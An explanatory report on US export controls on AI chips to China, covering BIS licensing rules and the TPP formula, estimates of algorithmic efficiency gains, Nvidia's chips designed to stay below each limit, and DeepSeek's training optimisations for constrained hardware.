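# The limits of chip-based export controls on AI, and proposals to control expertise and source code

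## What the chip controls restrict and what they are meant to achieve

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain countries, people or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the chips used to build artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the main target. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and has revised the chip rules almost every year. As of December 2026, exporters still need a licence to send the most powerful American chips to China, and BIS will normally refuse it. They may sell Nvidia's less powerful H200 there if BIS approves the individual sale, but Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chip.

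### Why chips

To build an AI model, a developer needs data for it to learn from, algorithms (the model's design and the procedure for training it) and computing power, or compute. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. In inference, the finished model is run to get answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells to data centres, suit the job because they perform a great many operations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needs of large models double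 every six to ten months.

Chips are the easiest of these inputs to stop at a border. Algorithms can spread through published papers or employees' knowledge, and much training data is on the open web. Chips are physical objects that have to be made, sold and shipped, and auditors can count them. Few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates the market, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the H200 for it. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Chinese firms like Huawei had 5.3% of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025, a share expected to fall to 2.2% by 2027.

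The weakness of controlling chips is that developers can use them without owning them. The same researchers point out that a Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country's data centre.

### How BIS decides on a sale

An exporter first classifies the item. Everything on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. The classification depends mainly on performance and partly on the maker's intended market. A gaming chip below a certain performance score is outside 3A090. For a gaming chip above that score, the exporter may be able to use a lighter notification procedure. According to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, the exporter must then supply the chip's performance figures and a data sheet showing whether the maker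 sells it for data centres or consumers.

Licence requirements also depend on a chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the requirements cover Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. China is in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. Since 19 November 2026 the requirements have also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that chips sold there end up in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

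The exporter then has to check who will receive the chip. A Chinese company's subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it is. The buyer may also work for a military or be on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence.

If a sale needs a licence, much depends on the review standard BIS applies. Under a presumption of approval, officials approve the application unless they find a reason not to. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, though officials can still make exceptions. Under case-by-case review, which falls between the two, BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. BIS can therefore change policy a good deal by moving a chip from one standard to another without altering any technical limit, as it did with the H200 in January 2026.

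### The score

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the text of ECCN 3A090, as printed in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step, D = A × B + C, contains a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Developers often choose shorter, less precise numbers because chips process them faster, and weighting by bit length offsets that gain in speed. If different lengths still give different scores, the highest score counts.

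Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, shows how the score is calculated. Nvidia's data sheet gives a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips multiplications when half of the numbers are zero. BIS counts only dense calculation, with nothing skipped. The dense figure is half as large, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, which leaves 989.5 trillion operations per second. The data sheet counts multiplications and additions separately, so this number equals 2 × MacTOPS, and the score is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The calculation at 8 bits is 1,979 × 8, which is also 15,832.

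The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. Lower limits also apply, depending on a chip's performance density, which is its TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of its logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating).

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
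| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density limits are meant to stop companies from selling small, efficient chips that fall below the main limit and that the buyer can wire together in large numbers. A data-centre chip with a score of 2,390, for example, escapes the first and third rows. To escape the other two, its density must stay under 3.2, which requires about 747 square millimetres of silicon, a very large and expensive die for such modest performance.

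### The rules since 2022

The first restrictions came in letters that BIS sent to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022. The companies now needed a licence to export certain chips to China, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini recounts in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. Lawyers call these is-informed letters. Each binds only its recipient, and BIS can send one without publishing a rule.

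The general rule followed on 7 October 2022, and its chip provisions took effect two weeks later. It created ECCN 3A090, which covered only chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with versions that met only one of these conditions. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans may give to Chinese chip factories.

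BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange condition and introducing the two categories shown in the table. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to many countries beyond China and to companies with a Chinese parent. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could follow the 2022 rule and that smaller firms would block lawful trade to be safe. BIS disagreed about the complexity but still simplified the calculation.

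In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. AI chips depend on this memory, and Chinese chipmakers need it for their own designs. The rule sets a bandwidth limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, generally remains exportable while its successors do not.

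Two more rules came out within days of each other in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for countries and companies that accepted security conditions. It also placed model weights under control for the first time. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gave 15 May 2025 as the date by which exporters had to comply with most of the rule. That month the new administration announced that it would not enforce it, and BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026. The second rule survived and requires chip factories to presume that any advanced logic chip they make belongs in 3A090.a, unless an approved designer vouches for it or its transistor count is low enough.

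Under these limits, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China was the H20, which it had designed for that purpose. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but in July it promised to grant licences. A larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. License applications to export chips to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American orders will not be delayed and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment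 on US soil, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sending chips made in Taiwan through the United States also lets the government collect a 25% tariff on them, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) by Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, with the best chip that could be exported to China under each set of rules. The B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 when that was the best exportable chip. It has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, the same ratio as under the original 2022 rule. The comparison covers only the theoretical peak performance of single chips. It leaves out memory, where the H200 is strong, and the number of chips each country has.

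Even so, few H200s have reached Chinese data centres. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was restricting the chips more tightly than Washington. Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous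 quarter (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

*Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Republic World article citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the quarter's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of that stock was not part of the quarter's sales or the count is too high.

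None of the November 2026 changes listed by Morrison Foerster withdraws the H200 policy, so exports under it are still legally possible, although the trade has stopped. The other 2026 changes tightened the controls. On 31 May BIS announced that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when they operate abroad, and the November rule added a licence requirement for data centres that give such companies remote access to large amounts of compute.

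### What the controls are for

Tang and Tran ask whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow it down or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Officials have at different times given reasons that fit each goal, and the same outcome can count as a success under one goal and a failure under another.

The first aim of the controls was to deny the chips to the Chinese military. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the targets as high-end chips "used in military applications", and Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler, quoted by DIGITIMES, also mentioned surveillance of Chinese citizens. Read narrowly, this aim is met if the army, weapons laboratories and security services cannot get the chips, however good Chinese chatbots become. But the narrow reading is hard to defend. Tang and Tran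 note that chips can change hands after import, and that China's policy of fusing military and civilian technology makes it unclear who the user is. BIS also argued in 2023 that advanced AI models can help to design weapons, and by that argument any strong Chinese model is a military concern.

A second aim is for the United States to keep a lasting lead over China. The January 2026 rule refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Supporters in Congress use similar language in a proposed amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, which describes protecting America's semiconductor advantage as essential to national security. The H200 rule reflects this aim by capping sales to China at one chip for every two sold in the United States. But the cap applies to each product separately and does not count the chips that Chinese factories make. Tang and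 Tran cite an estimate that it would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories were expected to produce in 2026. The United States could stay ahead under that rule while Chinese compute grew severalfold.

A more modest aim is delay, meaning that Chinese developers reach each level of capability later than they would with unrestricted chips. An impressive Chinese model does not show that the controls have failed at this, because nobody can observe how capable Chinese models would have been without them. BIS has at least acted as though time matters, defending the abrupt start of the 2022 rule on the ground that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Del Sozzo and colleagues think history gives little reason to hope for more than delay. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how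 during the industrial revolution, but rivals in the United States and continental Europe acquired them anyway. The researchers add that such restrictions give the target a strong reason to develop its own technology.

That last worry led to the newest aim, which is to keep Chinese companies buying American chips. This is nearly the reverse of the first aim. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that shutting American firms out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the H200 policy in January 2026 by saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports. Tang and Tran judged as early as February that the policy was failing, since Beijing was reportedly making some import approvals conditional on purchases of domestic chips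 and had not slowed its drive for self-sufficiency. The chips held in Hong Kong support their judgment. The same stockpile helps keep compute away from China, though Beijing could release it at any time.

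## How software improvements reduce the computing power a model needs

Export controls limit how many operations a developer can carry out, but a developer can reach the same test score with fewer operations by using a better model design, a better training procedure or cleaner training text. If these savings come quickly, a developer cut off from the best chips still reaches a given capability, after a delay that depends on the yearly rate of improvement. Researchers have measured that rate in several ways, and their central estimates range from about 1.1-fold to about 20-fold a year.

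### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from image recognition. AlexNet was the best program for labelling photographs in 2012. By 2019, developers could train an equally good program with 97.7% less compute, so efficiency had risen about 44-fold.

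Multiplying efficiency by the actual number of operations gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a starting year, when it equals 1. If it has since tripled, a training run of 10^24 operations produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 operations in the starting year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples every year, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency, grows 15-fold a year.

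Efficiency gains let a developer build a better model with the same chips, as the leading companies do, or an equally good model with fewer chips. A developer short of chips depends on the second option.

The formula assumes that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor in small and huge training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that estimates of the value of efficiency rest on this assumption, and that there is evidence against it.

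### Estimates from past models

The simplest way to measure progress is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it and plot the compute each one took against its release date. The line's downward slope is the rate of progress. The result depends on the score chosen, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, showed in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that estimates made this way can differ by a factor of about ten. Old designs can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so software seems to have contributed little, but an old design might never reach a hard score on any realistic budget, so software seems to account for nearly all the progress.

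The plots also tend to contain few models. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gives an extreme example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that monthly rate over a year would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They covered only pretraining, the large first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each model's size, the amount of text it had trained on and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. To these they fitted a formula of this form:

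loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the researchers estimated the other letters from the data. Bigger models that train on more text make smaller errors. To account for software progress, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a steady rate, so a 2023 model is treated as if it had more weights and more training text than a 2016 model with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

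Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. The researchers were wary of the 22,000 figure because they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

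Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised the more serious objection that the method treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If the most skilled developers also train the biggest models, the formula attributes part of their skill to model size, and the estimate of software progress comes out too low. If they train small models, the estimate comes out too high. Ho concedes in the Epoch AI post that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper's estimate.

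Another problem is that many benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to best reproduce 1,324 known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

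They then had to separate software from compute, using the relation

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the amount that extra compute adds and b is the quality of the software. To find k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

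This figure is fragile because a small change in k has a large effect on it. The first two Llama generations give progress of 5 and 4 times a year and the third gives 20, and the full range runs from no progress to 50 times a year. The researchers trusted the third generation least but had no strong reason to drop it. They excluded distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because the recorded compute for a distilled model leaves out what the larger model used. In the Epoch AI post, Ho lists two higher estimates, both 20 times a year. One comes from another statistical method in the same study, and the other from a separate 2025 study by Scher.

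Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how much of the progress all developers share. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first part of that period and the last. The midpoints of the two parts are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold per year, close to the 2024 estimate.

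Below the frontier, the savings were much larger. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a score of 15% shrank 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Only about half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) was shared progress, and the rest came from company-specific techniques that a rival cannot simply look up. A score of 15% is also modest, and at least one model had passed it by January 2023.

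### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which changes produced the estimated 22,000-fold improvement in software over a decade. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They started with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Nearly all current language models use its successor, the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which compares all the words in a passage with one another.

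Together, the tested improvements, including the switch to the Transformer, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then included other researchers' figures for changes they had not tested themselves, such as better training data. That brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

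Most of the missing gain seems to depend on size. When the researchers trained both designs at a series of sizes, the Transformer's advantage widened as the models improved. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach the more demanding loss of 2.5. Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they arrived at the following breakdown:

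| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this and adopting the Transformer, which both help more at larger scale, account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

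The extrapolation is bold because the LSTM runs, according to the Epoch AI post, stayed below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper also put the total at 6,930, more than double the current figure. But the Transformer's lead did grow with size in direct measurements, at least within the tested range.

This matters to a developer short of chips because the trend of threefold a year comes from a period when leading developers were also buying far more compute. Part of the yearly gain arose because the Transformer's benefits increased as training runs grew, and a developer whose compute stayed constant would not get that part. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models, each trained on more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year,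 but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which amounts to no progress on that measure.

A shortage of chips may also slow the discovery of better techniques. A technique that pays off only at large scale can look mediocre in a small test, so a laboratory needs many chips to find out that it works. The researchers estimate that at very small budgets, around 10^16 operations, the software gain over the whole decade was about 20-fold. Hardware following Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have improved 32-fold in the same time. Leading Chinese developers train at vastly larger scales, so this comparison overstates their handicap.

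Better training data may work in the opposite direction. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025 and budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the LSTM experiments, this is well short of the product of the separate gains, which would be about 44-fold.

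Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large models have room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, a developer with fewer chips gains relatively more from data work than the leaders do. The gain is limited, however, because most of their collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering it again brings diminishing improvements. Their rate is probably too low for the field as a whole, since they used small models and easy tests and did not study synthetic data, meaning text that other models generate.

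### How long a tenfold shortage lasts

With a yearly rate, it is easy to work out how long a chip shortage delays a developer. Suppose that a capability takes R operations today, that a developer can afford only B, and that efficiency multiplies by g every year. After t years the capability takes R / g^t operations. The developer can afford it once that figure has fallen to B, which happens when

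t = ln(R / B) / ln(g)

A developer limited to 10^24 operations has one tenth of the computing power needed for a capability that requires 10^25. If efficiency triples every year, the requirement falls to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two, and reaches the developer's limit after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 times a year, this takes about 5.1 years.

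| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Years to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5 times | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded | 3 times | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at growing scale | 2.1 times | 3.1 |
| Patel and Han, at fixed small scale | 1.57 times | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the two scale-dependent changes | 1.09 times | about 26 |

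The rates near the top come from models whose developers were mostly increasing their compute. Patel and Han held compute fixed, which is closer to the situation of a company that cannot buy more chips, but their largest training run was about one ten-millionth the size of today's biggest. The last row is too pessimistic as a forecast because it leaves out any future change as important as the Transformer and counts almost nothing for better data.

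The time software improvements take to close a gap in computing power grows with the logarithm of the gap. If they cut the computing power a model needs to a third each year, a hundredfold shortage lasts 4.2 years, twice as long as a tenfold one. If two developers had equal numbers of chips and equal time to train, software improvements would take 2.9 years to offset the B300's 23.6-fold lead over the H20 in performance score, and 1.2 years to offset its 3.54-fold lead over the H200. If the developer with the shortage also doubles its computing power every year, the tenfold gap closes in 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

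All of these figures measure how long a developer must wait to reach a fixed capability, not how far it is behind the leader, who benefits from the same improvements in the meantime.

### Post-training and inference

Almost every rate in the table describes pretraining. Post-training follows and shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Ho and colleagues deliberately left post-training out of the 2024 study. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and owe much of their skill to post-training. Gundlach and colleagues considered innovations only up to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues did include reasoning models, but their rate still reflects mostly pretraining because developers publish so little about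 the compute they spend on post-training.

The omission is large. Patel and Han themselves think many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. The Epoch AI post collects the available estimates. A single post-training technique has typically improved a model about as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by the equivalent of about ten times more compute. These are one-off gains, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly trend. Anthropic has published an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it.

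Ho's own best guess is that software improvements across all of training raise efficiency tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, they would make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power in one year, or in seven months to 3.3 years across the interval. Ho also gives a reason to doubt the guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year implies a difference in efficiency of about a million times, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho attributes much of the progress to better data and to changes that help at large scale. Ho also observes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

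Some post-training gains also shift compute from training to use. A reasoning model takes more compute to run because it generates a long chain of text for each answer. Estimates of training efficiency leave out this compute, but a company with few chips still has to supply it.

For inference, researchers can estimate software improvement from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that fall reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To exclude competition, they looked only at open models, which any company may run, and to exclude hardware, they divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a software improvement of about threefold a year.

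Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the exact figure as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and notes that it comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half. Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, one of them from image recognition, to get a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. At those rates, software improvements would make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power in 2.5 years, with a range of 1.1 to 5.5 years. The combined figure mixes training with inference, so it is only a rough guide to either.

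Cheaper inference helps a developer short of chips serve more users with a model of a given quality, but it helps much less with the newest models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer.

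## Chips designed to fall below the limits, and the models trained on them

Chinese developers have needed efficient software more than their American rivals because the chips they could buy were weaker in certain respects. Each time BIS set a numerical limit, Nvidia designed a chip for the Chinese market that fell just below it and kept most other features unchanged. Companies such as Tencent and DeepSeek then designed their models to use what those chips still did well.

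### How Nvidia stayed below each limit

A limit must use a quantity officials can measure, such as operations per second, and a chipmaker can reduce that quantity while keeping the chip's other capabilities. The commercial reward for doing so is large. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) put the Chinese market for gaming hardware alone at $33 billion at the end of 2023, and expected chipmakers to keep filling it with "marginally sub-threshold alternatives".

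Under the October 2022 rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was not controlled if its links to other chips ran slower than 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, which performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 624 × 8, or 4,992. Nvidia slowed its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the H800 has links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900 and does 64-bit arithmetic more slowly, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 is as fast as the H100 in the arithmetic AI uses.

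BIS brought both chips under the controls in October 2023 by dropping the condition on chip-to-chip links. By then Chinese companies had had about a year to buy the chips and had built up large stocks.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20. The ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated imply a TPP of about 2,370, which is 15% of the H100's and just under the limit of 2,400. Nvidia reused the H100's large die of 814 square millimetres, which keeps the performance density near 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could restore it to 900 gigabytes per second.

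The H20 also has more and faster memory than the standard H100. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, it has 96 gigabytes, read at 4.0 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes, read at 3.4. This matters most for inference. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read the model's weights and the data it has stored about all the earlier tokens. On long texts the chip spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Somala reports that the H20 produces up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 and, when serving few users at once, responds 25% faster.

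Somala also cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s have the peak arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.2 million. The limit on arithmetic speed therefore held back Chinese training far more than Chinese inference. BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, and its January 2026 rule is based on memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

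The RTX 4090D is a cut-down version of the RTX 4090 gaming card. The RTX 4090 scores 5,285 by Gupta and colleagues' calculation, above the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule begins to cover gaming chips. To make the 4090D, Nvidia removed 11% of the processing cores, which lowered the score to about 4,700, and kept the 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Chip | Parent | What Nvidia cut | What Nvidia kept | What caught it |
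|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | TPP of 4,992 | October 2023 rule |
| H800 | H100 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s; 64-bit speed | TPP of 15,832 | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | H100 | TPP, from 15,832 to about 2,370 | Fast links; memory larger than the H100's | Licence requirement, April 2025 |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | TPP, from 5,285 to about 4,700 | Memory | No later rule; the gaming limit still stands |

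Gaming cards are poorly suited to large clusters because Nvidia's driver software stops them from exchanging data directly. The block is only in the software, and in June 2024 Tiny Corp., an American start-up, published altered drivers that let RTX 4090s communicate directly. Gupta and colleagues expect such drivers to make Chinese data centres built from gaming cards more useful.

### Getting more out of a weaker chip

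A large model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more space, since the computer must also store the correction it is about to make to each weight and a running record of past corrections. Developers therefore split this data across many chips. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to do so for its model Hunyuan-Large. The chips must then constantly fetch pieces from one another. A chip with more memory needs fewer fetches, which is one reason the H20 is more useful for training than one would expect from its score.

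The biggest saving in arithmetic comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights among many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, each mixture-of-experts layer has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which the router picks eight. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense model with 72 billion weights and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

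Developers can also do more with a chip by using shorter numbers. A chip multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they take up half the memory. A developer that learns to train in 8 bits can therefore get up to twice as many operations out of an H800, whose TPP is the same at either length.

The difficulty with 8-bit numbers is rounding, because eight bits can represent only a few distinct values. The software has to scale each group of numbers to fit, and one unusually large number in a group pushes the small ones towards zero. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes scaling in small groups, such as 128 intermediate results at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group. DeepSeek also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of accuracy when it adds up 8-bit products, which in one test caused errors of nearly 2%. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's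 code moves the running total into a 32-bit format at regular intervals. In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training.

The remaining techniques deal with traffic between chips, where Nvidia had weakened the H800. DeepSeek's cluster had eight chips in each server. In practice, the links inside a server carry about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, while each chip's network connection to other servers carries about 40. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the token would cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek divided the experts into eight groups of 32, put one group on each server, and trained the model so that the router could choose experts on at most four servers. The token is sent once to each of those servers, and the fast links inside pass it to the right chips. Sending it out as 8-bit numbers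 also halves the outgoing traffic.

Even then, moving data took about as long as calculating. Chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip work on one batch of text while data for another batch is being moved.

Zhao and colleagues report that this work required setting aside up to 20 of the processing blocks on each H800 to handle only communication during training. Slow links also limit how fast a model can answer. They calculate that a system that spreads V3's experts across servers on ordinary network connections could produce at most 67 tokens per second for one user, while Nvidia's newer 72-chip system, with links of 900 gigabytes per second, could in theory reach about 1,200.

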